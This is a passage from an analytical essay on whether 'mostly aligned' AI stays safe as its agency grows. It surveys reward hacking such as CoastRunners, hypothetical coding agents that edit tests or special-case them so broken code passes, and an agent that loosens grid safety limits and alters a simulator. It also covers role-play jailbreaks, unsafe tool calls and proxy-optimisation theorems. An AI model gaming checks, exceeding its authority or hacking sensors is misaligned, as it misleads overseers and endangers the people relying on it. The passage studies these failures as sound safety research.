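A sceptic can also argue that a good record is evidence of good aims only if the system was able to behave badly, and weak agents often aren't. Leonard Dung's *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023) discusses a case that shows how inability could hide a bad aim. OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The company wanted the agent to win races but rewarded it for its score, which came from hitting targets along the route. The agent found a place where it could go round in circles, crashing into a wall and another boat, and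 score more than it could by racing.

As Dung points out, a less capable agent might not have found this trick and might have raced as intended. It would have behaved better than the stronger agent, although OpenAI would have trained both to maximise the same score. Anyone who called the weaker agent "mostly aligned" because it finished its races would have mistaken a lack of skill for alignment.

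Lack of skill can also make a system look less aligned than it is, as lack of knowledge did with Christiano's apple-buyer. Dung's example is a crude chess program that tries to win but loses to mediocre players. A weak agent's results, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence of its aims.

The argument from inability is sound, but it only limits what people can infer from a record, which still has meaning. The weaker boat does finish its races, and that is enough for someone who only wants an opponent to race against. They would be wrong to expect the same from a better player trained in the same way.

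### The case that it is meaningful

Dung argues that having a goal requires much less than Ngo's six traits and adopts a standard close to Dennett's intentional stance. A system usually meets this standard if it seeks the same state in many situations and returns to that state after a disturbance. Chess programs and language models can meet the standard, and a system that meets it can be misaligned.

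Dung's main example is ChatGPT as it was in January 2023. It sometimes stated falsehoods with confidence, and once insisted that 47 was larger than 64. Users could also get it to produce racist remarks or instructions for making a Molotov cocktail by asking it to play a role. OpenAI did not want any of this behavior. To show that misalignment caused it, Dung has to rule out inability, and gives three reasons for doing so.

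One sign that a system's failure wasn't due to a lack of ability is that the desired behaviour was no harder than what it was already doing. A program that can write fluent essays can write a sentence that isn't racist. Another is that more capable models sometimes behave worse because they are more capable, as when a model picks up a subtle stereotype that a smaller one would have missed. Finally, small changes to a prompt can improve the answers, and Dung takes this to mean that the model had the necessary knowledge but wasn't trying to use it.

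The argument about prompts is the weakest. One of Dung's examples is that GPT-3 did better at maths when the prompt told it to think step by step. But writing out the steps lets a language model do more computation, so GPT-3 may have been unable to solve some of the problems without them. The argument about difficulty is much stronger, at least for offensive remarks, since leaving them out takes no special skill.

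Dung concludes that ChatGPT's goal was probably a blend of predicting text and getting good ratings from people, which only partly matched what OpenAI wanted. A version that sought bad ratings would have been more misaligned, so misalignment comes in degrees. That is enough to rank two chatbots, but calling ChatGPT's aims "mostly" right would also require a definition of the bottom of the scale and a way to measure distance along it. Dung's example provides neither.

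Ngo objects that Dennett's approach works only when people already know which goals a system is likely to have, and that this is hard to know for a huge neural network. Dung can attribute a blend of text prediction and approval to ChatGPT because OpenAI trained it first to predict text and then to win approval. The attribution may be correct, but it relies heavily on knowing how ChatGPT was trained. Someone who had seen only its answers might not have arrived at it.

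The case for the record reading is simpler. Training gives chatbots tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or agreeing with the user, and these can be quite stable in systems that never plan. Researchers can count how often these tendencies appear. The tendencies also matter to users, because false reassurance about a symptom is just as bad for a person if the chatbot had no aim in giving it. If "mostly aligned" is shorthand for such counts, a weak agent can certainly be mostly aligned.

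### A thermostat, a chatbot and a coding agent

Three examples show where the readings give verdicts. The figures are invented.

| | Record | Aims | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat with a faulty sensor** | Mostly aligned: the room is at the right temperature on 90% of days | No verdict from behaviour alone | A verdict only if "more agency" means more rooms to heat |
| **Question-answering chatbot** | Mostly aligned: 98% of its answers are acceptable | Disputed, though a steady pattern in its errors would help | No verdict until someone tests the model with tools |
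| **Long-running coding agent** | Depends on whether people count steps, days or damage | A verdict is possible, because the agent reveals more about what it pursues | No verdict until someone tests longer runs or wider permissions |

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of AI research, argued that a thermostat can legitimately be said to have three beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (the room should be OK). McCarthy admitted that this was partly a provocation, since people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. A later draft, *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), compared the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. Nobody would need a concept of number if every collection had only one member, but a theory of numbers should still include one.

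Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, and on one day in ten the sun falls on its sensor, which then reads three degrees too high. The heating goes off too early and the room stays at about 17. In McCarthy's terms, the thermostat has the right goal but a false belief about the temperature. The 1983 draft quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which similarly warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the whole room is hot and make the bed too cold.

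On this diagnosis, the thermostat's aim is exactly right, and the fault lies elsewhere. But a thermostat with a perfect sensor and a rule to save fuel on sunny days would behave the same way. It would have a slightly wrong aim and no false beliefs. The owner couldn't tell the two apart by the room's temperature, and a thermostat does so little that there is hardly any other behaviour to check, so the owner would have to open the case or ask the manufacturer.

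McCarthy had a similar problem at home. The upstairs rooms became too hot because a valve was stuck and the controller tried but failed to turn off the flow of water. At first, one of two thermostats seemed to have a false belief, either about the rooms or about the hot water. Talking about beliefs and attempts helped to list the possible faults, but a plumber had to find the actual one.

Dennett adds that the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. Very little inside the thermostat ties its goal to temperature. This is also why the forecast reading mostly fails. If the owner connects the thermostat to ten more rooms, we can safely predict that all of them will be cold on sunny days. But to give it real choices, such as which fuel to buy, an engineer would have to add new machinery, and the old thermostat's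 behaviour doesn't help predict how that machinery would choose.

The chatbot's bad answers can provide more evidence of an aim. If they are unrelated, there is little reason to attribute them to one. But if nearly all of them agree with a mistaken user, and the chatbot keeps agreeing when the user changes the subject or the wording, then "it seeks approval" predicts its behaviour better than "it sometimes gets things wrong". Dung would then count approval as a goal. Ngo, who thinks a question-answering system could lack planning or any concern for outcomes, might still call the agreement a habit. They would agree about what the chatbot has done and could make the same predictions about its next answer.

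The coding agent gives an observer much more evidence. Suppose its instructions are to fix bugs, and it sometimes edits a test so that broken code passes. If its developers lock the test files, it might write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. If it does similar things in other projects, the best explanation is that it aims to pass tests, which is a proxy for working code. It has sought the same result in different ways and despite obstacles, so under the aims reading there is now something to assess. But there is still no fixed distance between passing tests and fixing bugs. How often the agent does one without the other depends on the work, as it does with closing tickets and solving customers' problems.

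### From chat to tools

Reading "mostly aligned" as a forecast matters most when a developer gives tools to a model with a good record as a chatbot. Researchers can test the forecast directly by giving one model the same requests with and without tools.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each came in three matched versions: an ordinary chat message, a message to a model with tools, and a message that pressured a model with tools to comply. The tools could, for example, start a wire transfer, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. A program checked every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or filling in an approval field with "skip_approval".

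The team tested five open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. These are the results for harmful requests without the added pressure. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls, all requests | Unsafe calls on requests it refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests it didn't refuse in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
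| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |

Good conduct in chat is some evidence of good conduct as an agent, since every model made fewer unsafe calls on the requests it had refused in chat than on the others. Llama's rate of unsafe calls was less than half as high on the requests it had refused. For Qwen the difference was small, and it still made an unsafe call on about half of the requests it had refused.

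Chat refusal rates are a poor way to choose between these models, though. Llama and Qwen refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls nearly twice as often. Mistral refused far fewer chat requests than Qwen and still did better with tools. Five models are too few to estimate a general correlation, but they do show that models with nearly identical refusal rates in chat can differ greatly in how safely they use tools.

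Command R's low rate illustrates the argument from inability, or at least from inactivity. The model used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Gupta and colleagues therefore attribute part of its apparent safety to how rarely it acts. If a developer made Command R more likely to use its tools, its record could get much worse without any change in its judgment.

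Safety reminders in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) also reduced unsafe calls on requests the models had refused in chat. Compared with a neutral prompt, the reminders lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama, and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. How much of a model's good conduct carries over from chat therefore depends partly on its instructions.

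Some of the effect may come from the wording of the prompts rather than the setting, because the prompts in the tool versions name particular tools. The program also flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs as unsafe, too few to explain the main results. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), an earlier study with a similar design, also found that models made unsafe tool calls in response to requests they had refused in chat.

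*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports an even larger drop. The same model, given the same harmful requests, refused 58% of them when the input had a chatbot's format and 3% when it had an agent's. The agent didn't necessarily do harm the other 97% of the time, since an agent can accept a harmful task and then fail at it. But if the chatbot earned its good record by refusing harmful requests, the agent showed almost none of that behavior.

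### Why conduct fails to carry over

One explanation is that training teaches models to refuse in words, which is a narrower tendency than avoiding harm. Gupta and colleagues looked for this tendency inside their five models. In each model, they identified a direction in its internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in chat, and that earlier research had linked to refusing. When the models had tools, activity along this direction was weaker in four of the five. In all five, weaker activity was associated with more unsafe tool calls.

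The researchers then restored the activity to its level in chat. This prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools at all. When they strengthened the activity enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls, the models also used tools less on harmless requests or produced worse output. This looks more like a general tendency not to act than an aim of avoiding harm, although the direction only partly explains why the models refuse.

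Training on agent tasks helps, as we would expect if training in chat produces a tendency tied to chat. *AgentAlign* (2025) describes a method that raised two models' refusals of harmful agent tasks to 79.5% and 85.8%. Their scores for carrying out such tasks fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and from 41.9% to 6.7%. Just telling a Qwen model to refuse was less effective, raising its refusals from 21.6% to 44.3%. Greater agency therefore does not inevitably lead to poor conduct with tools, but a developer who has trained a model only in chat has little reason to assume that it will behave equally well elsewhere.

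In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) offer a different explanation. They call it a "category error" to judge agents by how often they refuse. When a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a bomb, the harm is in the text, so a model can learn to recognise it. Whether an agent's action is harmful often depends on what authority the user has given it, which may not be clear from the text. "Delete last year's invoices" could be a proper request from one employee and a disastrous one from another. Li and Zhao report that even leading models exceed their authority in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to trick them.

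This can't fully explain the results with matched requests, because the models had already refused the same request in chat. Still, a chatbot that only answers questions seldom has to judge whether it has permission to act, so even a perfect chat record would be little evidence of how well it would judge this.

These comparisons test only a small increase in agency. Gupta and colleagues gave their models tools but no memory or planning system, so a model could fail with a single tool call. They also left the models unchanged. If Ngo is right that agency consists of abilities that training has to develop, then making a model pursue goals more persistently means training it further, which could also change its aims. The result would be a partly different system, so the original model's record would be weaker evidence about it than about the same model with new tools.

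## The case that more agency magnifies small misalignments

Many alignment researchers think that making a system more of an agent can turn a harmless flaw in its aims into a disaster, even if the aims stay the same. They argue that a strong agent, which pursues its aims more steadily, for longer and with more effect on the world, will find situations where those aims differ from people's wishes and bring them about. Training a model to pursue goals more persistently might also change its aims, but this argument doesn't depend on that.

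The classic statement of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. In one of the essay's examples, a mind with every human value except boredom might work out the best possible experience and then repeat it for ever. Yudkowsky has also compared a goal system that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits right, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

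The argument requires both that losing a single part of what people value can make the rest nearly worthless and that the system is powerful enough for its goals to determine what happens. Yudkowsky argues for these premises largely through examples, but several researchers have since proved that something similar is true under certain conditions.

### When an objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model that fits the boredom example. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. People can tell the agent about only some of the attributes, and it improves those for as long as it can.

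Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes, which are ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value of a state is the sum of the four. The squares of the attributes can't add up to more than 100, so the best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system will end up with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

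The other two fall to zero because, as long as any diversity is left, the system can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources for revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an agent with an incomplete objective settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum. In their simulation, the total rose at first and then dropped below its starting level, whichever two attributes the objective contained.

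A fall from 20 to 14.1 is short of ruin, which requires two further conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or arbitrarily bad. Diminishing returns can cause this, since extra revenue is then worth less and less relative to its cost. Second, at least one of the missing attributes must be able to fall far enough. If both hold, then for any level of value, however low, a deep enough fall in the missing attribute will take the total below it. This applies to every objective that leaves something out, however the agent optimises it.

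The objective must also stay the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining from an agent with incomplete objectives if they revise those objectives often enough and the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. Autonomy matters here because an agent that works unsupervised for weeks has, in effect, a fixed objective during that time.

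### Which flaws the model covers

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth examines these conditions in a world with two attributes, happiness and beauty. Value is their sum, and 2^happiness + 2^beauty can't exceed 20. An agent that maximises happiness alone will reduce beauty to its minimum. The last row of this table extends Neth's example to a world where beauty can fall much further.

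| Happiness and beauty at the start | Lowest possible beauty | Value at the start | Value after maximising happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 6 | 4.25 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 3 and 3 | −10 | 6 | −5.7 |

The agent and its objective are the same in all three rows. In the second row, maximising the wrong thing leaves people slightly better off, because they started with little and beauty could not fall far. In the third, the agent gives up ten more units of beauty to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32.

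Neth concludes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first condition is too weak, because it doesn't imply any harm unless an attribute can fall far enough. Neth also finds it too strong, because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly fail even with such a limit.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some attribute missing from the proxy objective is above its minimum today, and any state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than they are now. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. If no number of papers could make up for all of them being insignificant, the department will end up doing worse research than when it started.

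This condition is easy to believe, but it supports a milder conclusion, that things will get worse by some unspecified amount. Ruin is possible only if something people care about can get very bad. The results also concern only the long run, and Neth notes that they don't establish how soon the decline will begin.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study only proxies that leave attributes out. Neth points out that a proxy can also measure something that merely tends to accompany what people want, as closed tickets tend to accompany solved problems. The proof that missing attributes fall to their minimum still applies to such a proxy, but not to one that includes everything people care about and weighs it too simply, for example by treating unequal things as equally important.

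### One wrong state out of four

An agent might also judge nearly every situation correctly and get a few badly wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study this kind of flaw. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and people and the agent each give every state a value between 0 and 1. The agent's developers can guarantee only that these values agree on a certain share of states.

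The agent's optimising power, k, measures how strongly it can push the world towards the states it ranks highest. At k = 0, it leaves the probability of every state unchanged. As k rises, the expected value of the result *by the agent's standards* never falls, and in the limit the agent is certain to achieve the best result it can. The simplest case is a Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the starting probability of each state by exp(k × the agent's value for it) and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. MEG uses nearly the same formula to predict a goal-directed system, with β in place of k. But optimising power also depends on capability and reach, so a brilliant planner that can't act on anything has very little.

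Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if pursuing it with unlimited power reduces human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and kind of optimiser. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight. Diverting one train causes a delay, and diverting both causes a crash.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
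|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings. The next table shows what happens if the agent is a Boltzmann optimiser and all four settings start out equally likely.

| Optimising power | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value with a perfectly aligned agent |
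|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | under 0.01 | 0.90 |

The agent's values and its rate of agreement with people are the same in every row. At a power of 1, its flaw makes the outcome about 0.12 worse than a perfectly aligned agent's. At 10 the gap is about 0.61, and at 50 nearly all the value is lost. This is the clearest sense in which power can magnify a fixed misalignment.

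Cross and colleagues prove that the junction result generalizes. If people don't regard any state as perfect, and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever the guarantee allows even one wrong state. In the proof, the agent gives the worst state a value of 1. A junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings, so even a guarantee of 99.9% agreement would allow one wrong state, and therefore such an agent.

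The result is milder if people do regard some states as perfect. Suppose they gave 1.0 to both trains going straight on. An agent that was wrong only about the crash could at most rate it equally good, because the scale stops at 1, and some optimisers would then send the trains straight on. The agent would have to be wrong about both settings to be catastrophic. In general, if people's values take at least three different levels, the agent must misjudge every perfect state and one more. But a proxy can be dangerous without being catastrophic in this strict sense. Given the tie, a Boltzmann optimiser that started from equal chances would still crash the trains half the time.

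In worlds that vary continuously, no guarantee of this kind is strict enough. However few states the agent may misjudge, a catastrophic proxy can fit its error into a tiny region around the worst one. (Limiting the size of the agent's error in *every* state would be a different matter.)

Better agreement does raise the power at which the harm appears, though. Suppose the agent rates one of the 1,024 settings, a crash, at 1.0 and judges the rest correctly, with equal numbers worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. At a power of 10, expected human value is 0.87, the same to two decimal places as with a perfectly aligned agent, so someone who checked the results at that power would have very little reason to suspect the flaw. At 50 it is 0.63, and at 100 it is 0.01. A crash becomes more likely than not at a power of about 58. With a thousand times as many correctly judged settings, that threshold would rise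 to only about 127. A large improvement in accuracy therefore allows only a modest increase in power.

### Agents that value all the right things

Neth found that the earlier model left out proxies that include everything people care about but weight it differently. Cross and colleagues consider these too. They imagine a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. It has a fixed budget, so it can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many.

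Such an agent will always end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. The theorem is that every point on the frontier has some weighting that would lead a powerful agent there. One weighting leads to as many meals as possible and no satisfaction at all. The worst possible outcome is therefore the point on the frontier that people like least. That point could be very bad, but it would be the worst state of all only if the set of possible states had a strange shape, which Cross and colleagues call "possible, but not terribly natural".

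People also weigh things differently from one another, so by the same theorem, one person's values could be a harmful proxy for another's even if both cared about all the same things. A critic might object that the fragility argument therefore proves too much, since people with different values manage to live together. Its defenders can reply that this works partly because no person has anything like unlimited optimising power. If so, the danger comes from combining different values with great power, and an AI that weighed things as differently from us as we do from one another could work well as a colleague but do great harm if it governed us.

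### Why harm takes competence

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much designers would have to tell an agent about human preferences to make strong optimisation safe. They assume that the designers fix the agent's objective in advance and that this objective scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

Their argument depends on the difference between an uninformed policy and an uninformed objective. An uninformed policy is behaviour that reflects no knowledge of the world or of what people want. If an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot, the robot will probably just fall over. It is useless but safe, because it takes skill to do serious harm. A superintelligent robot with an untrained network as its *objective* would also be ignorant of what people want, but it would be extremely good at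 bringing about whatever state of the world the network scored highest, and that state might not include people.

They also describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get even one change accepted. A very capable agent trying to reduce outages might notice that most of them are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading passes a safety limit. It could then loosen the limits and alter the simulator so that its code still passed the tests. This would reduce the number of outages but raise the risk of a huge blackout.

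Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information that a safe objective needs. In simplified notation:

I ≥ (1/a) × D(s ‖ q)

Here I is the number of bits of information the objective contains about people's true preferences. The threshold s is the lowest average value that counts as safe, and q is roughly the average value from maximising an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities s and q. Finally, a is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in.

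D is large when safe outcomes are rare, because picking one out then takes more information. The factor 1/a is there because the agent probably can't reach a given safe outcome, so it needs a list of about 1/a alternatives.

Suppose a is one in a billion, s is 0.5 and q is 0.001. D is then about 4 bits, and the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is an enormous amount of human judgment, but it would fit on a phone. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes specified. Nobody has measured either quantity, so designers can't yet use the theorem to judge whether the requirement is demanding or impossible.

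The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. If so, an agent that learns how bad a blackout on Monday would be learns nothing about a blackout on Tuesday, and its designers have to deal with every possible future separately. People don't learn one another's wishes that way, and the success of reward models on answers that weren't in their training data suggests that AI systems don't have to either.

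Marklund and colleagues recognise this problem and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that have the same value, so that the requirement depends on the agent's chance of reaching any outcome in the group. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be equally hard to reach. This is plausible for groups of almost identical futures, but a capable agent could nearly always reach some future in which the grid stays up. If the agent could treat all of those futures as one group, 1/a would fall from billions to not much more than one. The bound therefore depends heavily on how broadly an agent can generalise about what people want.

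The proof also assumes that people's preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable, although people form their preferences in the world they live in. Even if the bound does apply, Marklund and colleagues prove that a weaker optimiser can still do some good with a crude objective, which matters for proposals to limit agency.

### From possible to likely

The theorems support claims of different strengths.

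| Result | Flaw in the agent's aims | What follows with enough optimising power |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | They leave out an attribute | *Every* such agent causes ruin, if the attribute can fall far enough and extreme states are all impossible or terrible |
| Neth | They leave out an attribute | *Every* such agent leaves people worse off than today, if Actual Balance holds |
| Cross and colleagues | They are wrong about a small share of states | *At least one* agent that passes the developers' test is catastrophic, unless people regard enough states as perfect |
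| Marklund and colleagues | They contain too little information about what people want | The *average* result is below the safety threshold, if the values of outcomes are independent |

None of these results shows that training will produce an agent with such a flaw. Cross and colleagues say they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned, and they admit that the proxy in their proof for continuous worlds isn't very natural.

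A misalignment can make a disaster possible without making it likely. Suppose the railway agent misjudges one of the four settings, chosen at random, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. Even with unlimited power, it will crash the trains only one time in 40. It will send both trains straight three times in four, and expected human value will be about 0.83, far better than leaving the switches to chance.

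The more options an agent can choose from, the more likely it is to choose one it has misjudged. Suppose an agent values 99% of settings correctly, and the best of these is worth 0.9. It gives the rest random values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 settings it misjudges ten, and there is a 65% chance that it ranks one of them first. With 10,000 settings the chance is over 99.99%. A strong enough optimiser will therefore almost certainly choose a misjudged setting, even though it agrees with people about 99% of settings.

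Since the errors are random, that setting will probably be typical. If typical settings are harmless, the agent's choice will be mediocre, but if most settings cause collisions, the choice will be disastrous.

To estimate the odds for real systems, researchers would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible set of aims. There is evidence that machine learning tends to favour simple functions, which might make an isolated error about the worst state unlikely. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. Cross and colleagues note that changing that language can make the probability of a given function as large or as small as you like.

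*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that some error is inevitable, because developers can't write down everything they want and no model perfectly learns even the objective they do write down. It then draws on mathematical work about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. That work treats an option's score as its true value plus an error. If true values are occasionally extreme and errors are modest, the option with the highest score will probably be very good. If instead errors are occasionally extreme and true values are modest, the highest score will probably result from a huge error, and choosing that option may be useless or harmful.

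The proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions, but Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI because a proxy can go wrong in so many ways. They add that nobody can find the turning point in advance, since that would require a mathematical description of what people want. This is a good reason for caution, but without that description nobody can show that the harmful case applies either.

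### Reward overoptimisation in experiments

Researchers can look for the turning point experimentally if they choose the true objective themselves. To train a chatbot on human feedback, developers typically ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict their preferences, and train the chatbot to get high scores from it. The reward model is a proxy for human judgment, and a chatbot trained hard enough may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

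Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. They remark that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy worlds had produced very similar curves.

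For reinforcement learning, this formula fits their results:

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model's answers and the original model's, so it measures how far training has moved the model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. For any positive α and β, all the gains disappear when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, and beyond that the model is worse than it was before training, if the formula still holds that far out.

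The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. They used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the same formula fitted the results well. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as the length of an answer. Capability can therefore reduce misalignment as well as magnify it, because a more capable model may learn a better proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation also occurs when a model writes several answers and a reward model picks the best, which is closer to what an agent does when it chooses between plans.

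In these experiments, more human feedback generally made stronger optimisation worthwhile, but it was unclear by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed an answer. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in the gold score was roughly proportional to

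√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles log M, so it roughly doubles the amount of optimisation that is worth doing but raises the best possible gain by only about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

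More encouragingly, Aouad and colleagues also prove that in their mathematical model, however much optimisation the developers allow, there is some proxy that keeps its gains, although extra optimisation brings no further benefit. So the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, though common in practice, is not inevitable for every proxy.

All these experiments vary how hard developers train a model, which is not the same as how much agency it has. Training a chatbot past the peak makes its answers worse, but doesn't enable it to do anything except answer. The difference matters when a proxy contains no useful information. In Aouad and colleagues' model, using such a proxy to choose an answer is, on average, exactly as good as taking the original AI model's answer. In Marklund and colleagues' otherwise similar model, using one to choose an outcome is far worse than doing nothing. Aouad and colleagues'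 model is a reasonable description of a chatbot choosing between answers it was already fairly likely to give. Marklund and colleagues' model may better describe an agent able to rearrange a power grid, because most ways of rearranging one would leave people without electricity.

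## The case that small misalignments can be tolerated

Most of the disasters in those proofs happen because an agent's aims are badly wrong about something. For example, the aims leave out an attribute that people care about, or the agent rates a train crash as the best possible outcome. People who think we can tolerate small misalignments expect training to produce aims that are slightly wrong about many things but not badly wrong about any. They argue that such aims need not do much harm, even in a powerful agent.

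### Human values as a region

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that people disagree about values and would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection. "Human values" therefore cover a range, and even one person might end up in different parts of it depending on how their reflection happened to go. If an AI's values fall within that range, a future shaped by that AI should be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other person.

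A larger region around this one contains values that incentives can keep in check. Even very bad people avoid doing anything too objectionable most of the time, because it isn't in their interest. Grace expects this second region to be smaller for more capable creatures, but not to vanish. Showing that alignment will be imperfect therefore doesn't show that it will end in disaster. Nobody knows how close an AI's values need to be to avoid one.

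Grace also thinks training may bring an AI's values quite close to ours. An AI that learns from a finite number of examples will end up some distance, d, from the values in them. But more data reduces d, and people also seem to learn many of their values from examples, so the gap between an AI and a person might be about as big as the gap between two people. Grace makes a large exception for the case where training produces an AI that has quite different aims and pretends to share ours, since d could then be any size.

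This changes how Grace reads Yudkowsky's example of a mind that lacks only boredom. Human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. But image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out noses.

### Small in what sense

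In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) accept that some small differences between an AI's values and people's are harmless. If the two are close for *every* outcome, even an extremely powerful AI can't do much worse than a perfectly aligned one.

To prove this, let V(x) be how much people value an outcome x, let U(x) be how much the AI values it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Of all the outcomes the AI could bring about, let b be the one people value most and a the one the AI values most. The AI therefore chooses a.

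1. V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε, because the AI overrates a by at most ε.
2. U(a) ≥ U(b), because the AI likes a at least as much as b.
3. U(b) ≥ V(b) − ε, because the AI underrates b by at most ε.

Together these give V(a) ≥ V(b) − 2ε. If values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02, people lose at most 0.04. They could lose the full 0.04 if, for example, the AI rates an outcome worth 0.90 and another worth 0.86 at 0.88 each, and picks the worse one.

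The proof doesn't use the number of outcomes the AI can choose from. If the AI is too weak to get its first choice, people may lose more than 2ε, but the extra loss is no greater than the AI's shortfall by its own standards. More optimising power reduces that shortfall, so with this kind of error it improves the guarantee. The railway agent's behaviour is consistent with the bound, because it overrated the crash by 1.0, and with an ε of 1.0 the bound allows people to lose everything.

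Jenner and Treutlein think real errors will be more like the railway agent's. They expect an AI's values to be nearly perfect in situations that people understand easily and completely wrong in some others. For example, an AI that learns from human approval might judge most situations correctly but also place a high value on hacking the sensors that people rely on, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. The AI would misjudge only a small share of situations, but its values would still be very wrong if we measured them by the worst one.

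They answer the point about faces similarly. An image generator shows that AI can produce more examples of something it has seen many times. To do better than any human, an AI has to search for whatever scores highest, and the image that a face detector scores highest doesn't look like a face. This is a good reply to Grace's evidence, which is about typical outputs. It shows that a good typical output can't rule out large errors, not that they are inevitable.

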